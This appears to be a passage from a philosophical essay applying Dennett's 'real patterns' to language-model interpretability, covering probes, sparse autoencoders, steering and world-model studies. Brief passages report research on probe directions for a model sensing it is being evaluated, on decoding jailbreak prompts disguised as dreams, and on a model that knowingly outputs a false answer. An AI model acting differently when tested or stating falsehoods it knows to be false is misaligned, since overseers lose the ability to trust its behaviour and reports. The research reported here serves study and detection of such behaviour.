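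No pattern holds for every possible input. People stop recognizing birds in fog, and no model could sort passages in which every letter is scrambled. The new inputs need to separate the concept from proxies such as flying. In a million more passages from the original collection, the labels "bird" and "flying" would still differ only one time in ten. A few hundred passages about kiwis and bats are better evidence. The inputs have to vary until every plausible proxy gives different predictions from the concept. The claim that the model has BIRD then extends about as far as the kinds of input the researcher has tried.

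### From new wording to new combinations

Some kinds of variation separate a concept from more of its proxies than others do. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, though a model could pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

| Change | Example | Proxy it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "A gull stood on the wall" instead of "There was a gull on the wall" | a sentence pattern |
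| New topic | an insurance claim for a stolen parrot | the vocabulary of nature writing |
| New language | a French passage about a penguin | English words |
| None of the usual words | "the animal on the Great Seal of the United States" | names of birds and words such as "nest" |
| Free recombination | a penguin sues an airline over a lost suitcase | familiar combinations of ideas |

Even the first of these can cause serious trouble. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common way to look for a model's representation of being tested. Researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, do the same for prompts that read like ordinary use, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction for "being evaluated". Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, formed all 36 possible pairs, and used the same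 tasks in every prompt.

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. When Noël used the same pair of wordings on two separate halves of the tasks, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings, the cosine was 0.37. About 27 percent of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, while 40 percent was specific to the evaluation wording and 32 percent to the wording for ordinary use.

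Changing the wording could also reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the score for sensing evaluation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of wordings. The usual test items were also flawed because a simple classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes almost perfectly. Adding wordings would therefore improve the comparison between models, while adding test items would hardly help. Noël estimates that about nine wordings are needed, on charitable assumptions, but researchers now typically use one.

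Noël's results are about the measuring method and don't settle whether models represent being evaluated. A defender of real patterns can look for the concept in what the wordings share. For BIRD, this means building the direction from many kinds of sentence and testing it on other kinds. Getting nearly the same direction from new passages with the same wording is a very weak test.

Changing the topic is a useful test when the old topic was correlated with the concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured the effect of such correlations. They generated about 380,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and gradually increased how often particular values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models and checked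 how well these methods still identified each concept.

The probes got worse only once the correlation reached about 0.5. The bird researcher's original passages have a correlation of 0.8 between birds and flying, so we would expect her probe to fail. Correlations this strong are not unusual in real texts. In the biographies that Klein used, 85 percent of the surgeons were men and 91 percent of the nurses were women. Mueller and colleagues note that nobody can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of exceptions can be enough in theory. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, remained stable even at the highest correlations.

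They also found that most of the autoencoders' directions responded to only one concept, but strengthening the main direction for one concept often affected several others. With one standard type of autoencoder in the smaller model, the effect on the intended concept was on average about 0.3 times the combined effect on the unrelated ones. So even if a direction responds to text about birds and not to text about flying, strengthening it can change what the model writes about both.

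The best-known evidence for transfer across languages comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in it for the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction was active for English descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for pictures of the bridge, so no list of English words could capture the pattern.

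A direction for famous landmarks would have responded to all these inputs too, so the researchers also checked that the strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Other bridges and other sights in San Francisco produced weak activations at most. To generalize in the required sense, a direction must respond to varied instances of its concept and respond strongly only to them. If a supposed BIRD direction responds to both birds and bats in forty languages, it generalizes very widely but is a direction for something other than birds.

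The results for grammar are similar but more mixed. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which models' grammatical representations carried over from one language to another, but add that these representations do not always generalize the way people's do.

### Evans's generality constraint

The generality constraint requires concepts to recombine freely, so anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a concept of.

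A description that combines concepts can be much shorter than a list of every thought. With 50 animals and 40 properties, 90 concepts and a rule for combining them replace a list of 2,000 possible thoughts. The researcher can test such a description by leaving some combinations out of her data and checking whether it predicts the model's answers about them. After the story of the penguin and the airline, for instance, she could ask the model whether the plaintiff has feathers. This is a better test than asking for the story, because the model has to draw a conclusion about the penguin as a bird.

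Philosophers disagree about how general the ability has to be. Evans limited it to combinations that make sense, so someone need not be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp rejects this limit because people can understand such sentences and draw conclusions from them, for example that Caesar is not divisible by four. Peter Carruthers thinks Evans's constraint is too strong. He holds that an animal has a concept if it can combine that concept with some of its others, and that even honeybees can do this.

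On the real-patterns view, there is little need to choose one of these as the true requirement. A system that recombines BIRD with everything supports more predictions than one that recombines it only with places and foods, and we can describe the weaker system as having a pattern that covers fewer cases. Someone who follows Evans will reply that a bee's "flower" is not a concept at all, but this seems to add no further prediction once both sides agree on which combinations the bee can handle.

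There is some evidence that models contain reusable parts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on small language models for six moral concerns, such as care and authority, and for the fifteen dilemmas that set one concern against another. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of agony. If the model represented this dilemma as just care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane spanned by the directions for care and authority.

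The share of a dilemma's direction that lay in the plane defined by its own concerns was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched concerns, but most of each direction lay outside that plane. The model therefore partly reuses its representations of the concerns, but adds a lot that is specific to the conflict. The directions are also rather uncertain, because there were only 32 pairs of training sentences per concern. Evans's constraint is about what a thinker can do with a new combination, and we can't determine that from directions alone.

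### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Behavior can fail to generalize in the same way a probe can. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example, or editing one.

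The models failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. For judging examples, Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so about 27 percent of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

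"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it. A correct definition is good evidence of understanding in a person, because hardly anyone can define a haiku correctly and still be unable to recognize one. This link between defining a concept and using it is a pattern found in people, and it generalizes poorly to these models. Someone who hears a correct definition and is 95 percent confident that the model will classify the next example correctly needs about 1.24 bits per question to record whether it does, more than if they had guessed. If their confidence matches the models' actual accuracy, the definition still saves about 0.15 bits per question.

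All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Models have improved greatly since, but they still use concepts inconsistently. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested newer open-weight models on puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule based on one of 16 concepts, such as "center" or "above and below", and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model tested, got 63 percent right, compared with 10.5 percent for the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B. The models did well on spatial concepts and worse on comparing and counting objects. Every model solved steadily fewer puzzles as the number of cases it had to get right rose from one to ten. The models often found a rule that worked for some cases but failed to apply it to the rest. Larger models may well do better, but the test shows why one correct answer per concept isn't enough.

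### Accurate orbits without Newton

A system can also predict the kind of data it was trained on almost perfectly and still lack the concept an observer would naturally attribute to it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network as a language model on ten million simulated solar systems. Even in solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' next positions.

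Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits of planets by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them. To find out whether the network had anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When they gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

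Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. After training on lists of moves, the networks nearly always produced legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. For a network that only has to predict moves, the set of legal next moves is a very good proxy for the board, but it is not enough to work out, say, who has more pieces.

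Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the outcome depends heavily on how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, which made it hard for their network to learn which positions were close together. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

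When a network was given only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the force from it, accounting for 99.9 percent of the force's variation. When a second network was given a hundred positions, the probe accounted for only about 90 percent of the variation in the force, but 99.8 percent in the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. The second network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. It made better long-range predictions than the first.

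So the second network has a real pattern, but it is Kepler's rather than Newton's. The two patterns give nearly the same predictions for ordinary orbits, but their predictions would differ if, for example, a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues conjecture that only a Newtonian network would predict such unfamiliar cases correctly. On the real-patterns view, these cases are the test that matters, because someone who credits the network with FORCE is predicting what it will do in them.

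### Noise, a narrower concept or none

Suppose a model sorts birds correctly 80 percent of the time over a wide range of passages. That number alone doesn't determine whether the model has the concept, because the errors might be spread in very different ways.

If the errors are scattered at random over 1,000 passages, listing them takes about 722 bits, 278 fewer than a plain list of the model's answers. This is like Dennett's bar code pattern with 20 percent noise, and the model has BIRD, though unreliably. If all the errors are about bats and flightless birds, "flying animal" describes the answers with almost no exceptions. The model then has a different concept, whose description is much shorter than "BIRD with many mistakes". Philosophers who are realists about content have more to say about how to choose between such similar concepts. If the model is right about robins in English, wrong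 about them in French and right about geese only in the past tense, and no short description covers these facts, then there is no concept to attribute beyond a list of successes.

Human mistakes are often of the second kind. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that teachers can rely on short exams because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. We can describe how that person understands haiku with only the concept and one correction.

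Mancoridis and colleagues tried to find out which kind of mistake the models were making by asking them to produce examples and non-examples of a concept and later to judge their own answers. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers in about 32 percent of cases, which looks like noise or an unstable concept. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was only about 2 percent, although it misjudged nearly a quarter of the examples the researchers gave it. DeepSeek-R1 may have had a consistent but slightly different concept, or its own examples may have been easier to judge.

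People also slip for reasons that have little to do with their concepts, such as tiredness or a confusing question. Observers excuse these slips because they are often predictable and because people usually correct them when someone points them out. Models deserve the same treatment. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a test in which critics asked models to pretend that "glart" could mean both an alien creature and the action of pleasing, and to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. They doubt that many people could answer this, and report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted, with a sensible reservation about how the new verb works.

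They also suggest that a model may use one system to answer explicit questions about language and another to produce ordinary text. Many people likewise speak grammatically but can't state any rules of grammar. If a model uses separate systems to define a concept and to apply it, the quality of its definition predicts little about how well it can apply the concept. The researcher should then count answers that define the concept separately from answers that apply it, and attribute BIRD to the model only for tasks where doing so improves her predictions.

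## How much predictive payoff is required, and whether the pattern must be a cause

The bird researcher will attribute BIRD to the model only where doing so improves her predictions. To measure the improvement, she has to find out how well simpler methods could predict the model's answers.

### Bits saved per answer

Suppose the researcher collects new passages about animals and asks the model after each one whether the animal lays eggs, and the model answers "lays eggs" 70 percent of the time. An observer who knows only that figure needs 0.88 bits to record each answer. Before asking, the researcher reads the model's BIRD state with her probe and predicts the answer from it. She is right 90 percent of the time, so she needs only 0.47 bits, and the concept seems to save 0.41 bits per answer.

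But a colleague who never looks inside the network does almost as well. He predicts "lays eggs" whenever the passage contains a word such as "nest", "beak" or "hatch", and he is right 88 percent of the time.

| What the observer uses | Accuracy | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 percent figure alone | 70% | 0.88 |
| The list of words | 88% | 0.53 |
| The model's BIRD state | 90% | 0.47 |

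The concept's *predictive payoff* is how many bits it saves compared with the best simple alternative. Here, the payoff is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits per answer, about a seventh of what it first seemed to be.

A betting example shows how small this predictive gain is. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds using the list of words. If the researcher always divides all her money between the two answers in proportion to the chances she gives them, her money doubles about every 17 bets in the long run. Against a bookmaker who knew only the 70 percent figure, it would double about every 2.4 bets. She gets rich either way, as Dennett's bettors do, but against the second bookmaker she could have achieved most of that growth rate using the list of words alone.

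The figure of 0.06 assumes that she replaces the list with the BIRD state, but she could use both. If their predictions differ for only 2 percent of the passages, using both hardly helps. If they differ for 10 percent, and the BIRD state is right in 60 percent of those cases, using both takes about 0.42 bits per answer, 0.11 fewer than the list alone. In that case 0.11 is the fairer figure, because the code-length formula for concepts adds the concept to the baseline instead of replacing it. In a sample of 1,000 passages, though, that figure would depend on 100 disagreements split 60 to 40, which is barely distinguishable from chance. She would learn more by writing passages for which the two predictions differ, such as one about a kiwi that uses none of the words on the list.

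The probe must also save at least as many bits as it takes to describe. If it saves 0.06 bits per answer, a direction that takes 32,000 bits to state needs about 530,000 answers to make up for its length. In the earlier example, learning the probe with online coding took only about 1,200 bits, which 20,000 answers would save.

Dennett sets no minimum payoff. He remarks in a footnote that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety percent of a chess player's legal moves, which is why chess is still interesting. An observer who narrows 30 legal moves to three saves about 3.3 bits per move but still often guesses wrong. By this standard, a pattern is real if its payoff persists on new passages and justifies the effort of obtaining it. A payoff of 0.06 bits makes BIRD a faint pattern on this question, but it may be much stronger on others.

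### What decoded concepts add in practice

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict a model's behavior from a short list of concepts. An encoder takes activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned directions at each token. A decoder, an adjusted copy of the same model, receives this list and answers a question about the model. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions, much as the concept BIRD has to help predict feathers, eggs and nests.

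Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on what the model assumed about 78 attributes of its users, such as their employment, and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough training, the decoder was about as accurate as one that read the full activations, so the short list kept nearly all the information useful for this task. The directions of an ordinary sparse autoencoder did much worse in the same role, although they are often easier to interpret.

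This comparison measures what the concepts lose relative to the full activations. Measuring what they gain over a simpler method requires comparing them with a reader who sees only the text. Huang and colleagues did this for *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder named the harmful action in 50 percent of cases. Every other method stayed below 30 percent, including showing the model a transcript and asking it what happened. For a more complicated disguise, the short list of concepts lost important information, and the decoder did more than three times as well with the full activations.

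A direction that is useful for prediction may also have a surprising label. In one example, the model assumed its user was a man, and the relevant directions were automatically labeled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". These directions help predict what the model assumes about the user, but calling either of them the concept MAN would require more evidence.

The predictive payoff is harder to calculate for Anthropic's study of emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and computed a direction for each emotion from the activations. They then measured the activations along these directions just before the model replied to a user. These values correlated at 0.87 with the average values during the reply, compared with 0.59 for values measured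 at the end of the user's message. If the values follow bell curves, predicting the reply's values from these two points saves about 1.0 and 0.3 bits per value, respectively. But the test used only eight prompts. It also used the same directions to measure both the prediction and the outcome, so it mainly shows that the network's state predicts its own later state.

Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment on preferences predicted the model's outward choices. The model chose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. An activity's score had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the activity activated the "blissful" direction, which accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A person who read the list could also guess that the model would rather "be trusted with something important to someone"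 than help defraud elderly people, so the direction's predictive payoff is whatever it adds to such guesses.

The researchers did rule out one very simple rival, counting emotional words. They took a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, although the emotional words were the same.

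In *ChainSearch* (2026), a linear probe used a model's activations to predict whether the model's written reasoning on an artificial search task would end in the right answer. By the end of the reasoning, the probe had about a 94 percent chance of scoring a successful run higher than an unsuccessful one. An observer might have made similar predictions from simpler signs, such as a run's length or amount of backtracking, but a separate check indicated that long or backtracking-heavy runs were not the main reason the probe improved toward the end.

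### Dennett's footnote on causal powers

A pattern in a language model could have a good predictive payoff and still have no influence on the model's answers. A botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use its rings to find out about droughts. Critics of the real-patterns view say that a probe may likewise read information the network never uses, and that such information isn't one of the network's concepts.

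Dennett faced a similar objection when some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. In footnote 22 he replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the relevant kind has "ipso facto discovered a causal power", meaning something that affects what happens later, which one can test by changing one thing and watching another. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. How passersby understand the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's color or lettering does, so the sign draws people by producing a belief.

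The example is convincing because someone can change the meaning and the lettering separately and count the customers. Prediction alone would not be enough, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one. Dennett's claim is narrower than it sounds, because it is about regularities that good design produces and selection preserves. A bird's wing, for example, follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Training might preserve useful regularities in a network in the same way, but it can also leave readable by-products.

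*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes what seems to be such a by-product in the language model Minerva-7B. The researchers used 25 prompts for which the model suppressed the true answer and gave a false one. A linear probe could detect the falsehood from the activations, but removing the probe's direction did not restore the true answer for any of the prompts. Removing the direction for the false word restored it for 11. Manipulating the probe's direction, as Dennett recommends, therefore revealed no causal power.

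A null result like this may occur because the network keeps a copy of the information elsewhere, or because the researchers edited the wrong layers. In Minerva, the falsehood was easiest to decode about a third of the way through the network, well before the layers they edited. So the result is good evidence that this direction in these layers doesn't control the answer, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

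A defender of Dennett can also attribute the causal power to the model's overall state rather than to one direction. If the researcher changes a passage about a penguin into one about a bat, the model stops predicting feathers. This is like changing the meaning of the sign. Footnote 22 therefore supports attributing BIRD to the model as a whole, but not locating it in the probe's direction. Confirming that location requires a separate edit to the direction itself.

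Sometimes removing a direction does confirm that the model uses it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied a direction associated with abandoning a correct answer. In a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, where the direction had easily passed a validation test, removing it reduced such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about 27 percent. In a smaller version, where the direction had failed validation, removing it changed nothing. If a direction can be decoded well, that may therefore be some evidence that the model uses it, although this comparison covers only a few models.

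### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the critics' demand into experiments. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can get the property wrong for a particular input.

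A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a property, but does not show that the network uses it. To test for use, Harding proposes an *ablate* intervention. This must make the property harder to read for every probe that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads it, while leaving information about other properties nearly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information.

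When removing information from a model makes its predictions worse, it matters how they get worse. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If it uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 percent each. If the model switches to "was" instead, its prediction may be worse, but this is no evidence that it had been using the subject's number.

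The usual way of removing a direction doesn't quite meet Harding's condition. Setting *w · h* to zero leaves the probe with a score of *b*. If *b* is −3 and the probe turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, it is now 95 percent sure that every passage is not about a bird. The edit has given the network false information instead of removing information. Moving the activation to the probe's threshold avoids this:

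*h′ = h − (w · h + b) w*

The probe's score is now zero, so it gives "bird" and "not bird" equal probability. Other probes may still detect the property, so Harding recommends training several and checking the edit against all of them.

An edit meant to change one property can also change another if the network represents the two in similar directions. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is absurd. "All birds fly, penguins are birds, so penguins fly" is valid, but people and language models are more inclined to accept an argument when its conclusion is plausible. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that models represent validity and plausibility in closely aligned directions. Steering along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments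 of validity, and models in which the two were more closely aligned were more biased by plausibility. So an edit can change the judgments, as a critic demands, without showing which of the two concepts the model used. Harding suggests testing on inputs where one of the correlated properties is present without the other, and comparing each edit with random edits of the same size.

The test for misrepresentation uses a *correct* intervention, which moves the activation toward the true label and again leaves other properties unchanged. Harding imagines that the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, moving the activation toward "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

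The bird researcher could do the same with a passage about a kiwi where the model predicts "fur". If the probe reads "not bird", and moving the activation toward "bird" makes "feathers" the most likely next word, the model had misclassified the kiwi. If the model still predicts "fur" after the change, the error came from something else.

Realists treat the possibility of error as a test of whether a state has content. On the real-patterns view, errors matter because they affect how much the state helps with prediction. If a model is usually right about which animals are birds, an observer who also knows which animals are birds can already predict it very well. Knowing the model's BIRD state improves those predictions only when the model has misclassified the animal.

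### Directions that predict better than they steer

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both decodability and causal use for the same directions. They studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated the model's mapping from an item to its parent category, such as from Paris to France, and used it to find a direction for each category. They estimated these mappings on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

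*Accuracy* measured how often the correct category's direction was the best match for the item's activation. *Causality* measured how often an edit changed the answer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to over 0.9, and causality was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7. Random edits of the same size almost never worked, with a success rate of 0.0014 in Llama 3.1 8B.

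The two measures came apart most clearly in Qwen3 14B and, for every model, in research topics.

| Model | Organisms: accuracy | Organisms: causality | Research topics: accuracy | Research topics: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

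The low causality in Qwen3 14B counts against these particular directions, not against the model having concepts of kinds of organisms. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the models had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so something in Qwen3 14B was producing the right answers.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing whether the model draws conclusions from concepts. They changed only an item's immediate category, then asked the model about the larger ones. In one successful case, they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model also favored Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. When an edit in Llama 3.1 8B should have moved a place to another continent, the model's answer changed for the country in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. When the new country was in the same region,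 the answers about region and continent stayed correct 85 percent of the time. One concept that explains several changed answers is a better candidate for a real pattern than a separate edit for each answer, but it is odd that the continent changed more often than the country.

The gap between reading and steering exists partly because a probe uses any direction that helps it classify, even one with little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. The restricted probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary ones and were better for steering. The median improvement was 118 percent in Gemma, 57 percent in Qwen, 23 percent in Mistral and 17 percent in Llama.

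The direction that best separates the classes can also work poorly for controlling the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how a version of Llama resolves conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in plain text and another to answer in a data format. The direction that best separated the cases had a steering score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of several probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530.

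Results from other networks are similar. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Probes could decode many useful facts from the activations, such as which Sudoku rules a partial solution broke. Removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones, while replacing a network's entire state had much larger effects. The state as a whole clearly affected the solution, but the probes hadn't found the parts of it responsible.

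In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same components of a model detect a concept and determine the next word. They broke the network's computations into many small features and traced which ones contributed to a probe's score and which to the next word. They then removed the features that contributed to only one of the two.

For toxic language in the model Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe's features reduced the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the next word's features changed the word every time and barely affected the probe score. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25 percent of cases.

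Part of this separation comes from the design, since Palit and colleagues removed features they had selected because they mattered to one target and not the other. Removing features that belonged to both sets changed the next word in 17 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the concept and the model. The next word is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and continues neutrally with "removed". The model might not need to recognize the toxicity to choose that word, but might need to if someone later asked why a moderator deleted the message. Before concluding that a network doesn't use a concept, a researcher should test the network on questions where the concept is relevant.

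Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 of their emotion directions while the model considered half of the activities. Emotions that had predicted the model's preferences more strongly also changed them more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then win about 77 percent of its comparisons with "blissful" added and about 15 percent with "hostile" added.

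### The Othello board and the chess computer

The best-known experiments on whether a network uses what a probe can read from it use Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the moves the network predicted were almost always legal. A non-linear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2 percent, compared with about 20 percent for a linear probe.

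Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board from them. If the network used its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the new one. After the edits, its predictions averaged about 0.1 errors when judged by the new board, compared with 2.7 without the edits. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been relying on similar games it had memorized.

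Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that a linear probe could read the board with over 99 percent accuracy if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by color. Earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept. However, Vafa and colleagues found that such networks often fail to distinguish boards that have the same legal moves, so the network's representation of the game seems less complete.

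The Othello results also show how payoff and causal use are related. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the list of moves, without looking at the activations. In ordinary games that board predicts the legal moves perfectly, so the board that a probe decodes from the activations adds almost no payoff. When researchers edit the activations, the decoded board does add payoff, because it gives nearly correct predictions of the network's output while the real board gives wrong ones.

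A defender of real patterns can include runs in which researchers edit the model's internal states in the record that the concept has to describe. A state that the network uses would save bits on both ordinary and edited runs, while a by-product would save bits only on ordinary ones. This gives the critics most of what they want, because a good description then has to predict causal use as well. Someone who reads only the model's ordinary output has less reason to care about edited runs, and can accept a by-product as a good pattern if it predicts that output well. Critics who think that use is part of having a concept will still object, but they disagree with the defender only about states that predict ordinary behavior and fail under every suitable edit.

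Dennett's chess computer shows why the defender should not ask for more than this. A programmer could find and change the program's record of where its queen is, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello squares. The program's "belief" that it should get its queen out early isn't stored in any one place, but it still passes the test in footnote 22. Rewriting enough of the instructions behind it would change how the program opens its games, and its opponents' predictions would start to fail.

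## Rival patterns and trivial patterns

Two opponents of Dennett's chess computer could describe its play differently and still predict its moves equally well. If both descriptions pass the real-patterns test, it is unclear what the program believes. The problem would be worse if a clever enough observer could attribute any belief to any program using a description that passes, because passing the test would then tell us nothing about what a program believes.

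### Brown and Jones interpret Ella

In Dennett's own example of rival descriptions, Brown and Jones, the two bettors from his dot pictures, each interpret a woman named Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their interpretations are broadly similar but differ in detail because each man simplifies her differently. Both then bet on what she will do.

Brown and Jones usually agree and are right. Sometimes they agree and are wrong, and both treat the error as noise. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and there may be no regularity in who is right that either could use to improve. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

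Dennett grants that the evidence in the moments before Ella's death would favor Brown, and that an observer with enough detail might have predicted the act earlier. But the observer could get this detail only by giving up the intentional stance and studying the processes inside Ella, which both interpreters had chosen to ignore as noise. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns here and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue". But he thinks an interpreter is simply wrong if they have to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then have to explain that mistake too.

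Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about what Ella will do (the numbers are invented). Both are right 850 times and both are wrong 50 times. They disagree the other 100 times, and each is right in half of those cases. Each is therefore right 90 percent of the time, and correcting either one's errors takes about 469 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list of what Ella did. Comparing code lengths can't show which interpretation is better unless one takes fewer bits to state.

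Someone who uses both interpretations needs fewer bits. When Brown and Jones agree, they are right 94 percent of the time, so correcting those 900 predictions takes about 279 bits. The 100 disagreements take one bit each, for a total of 379. Over a long enough record, saving 90 bits per 1,000 predictions outweighs the bits needed to state the second interpretation. The best description therefore uses both interpretations and gives even odds wherever they conflict. This fits Dennett's view that neither is the true one. It also means that attributing beliefs to Ella gives no guidance on the question anyone who knew her would most want answered, whether she will kill herself.

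In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as different Turing machines. They disagree only about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no answer to the question of which Turing machine it really is.

### Different features from the same data

Networks have rival patterns of this kind too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each learned 32,768 features from the same 8 billion tokens, presented in the same order. The two runs differed only in their random starting weights.

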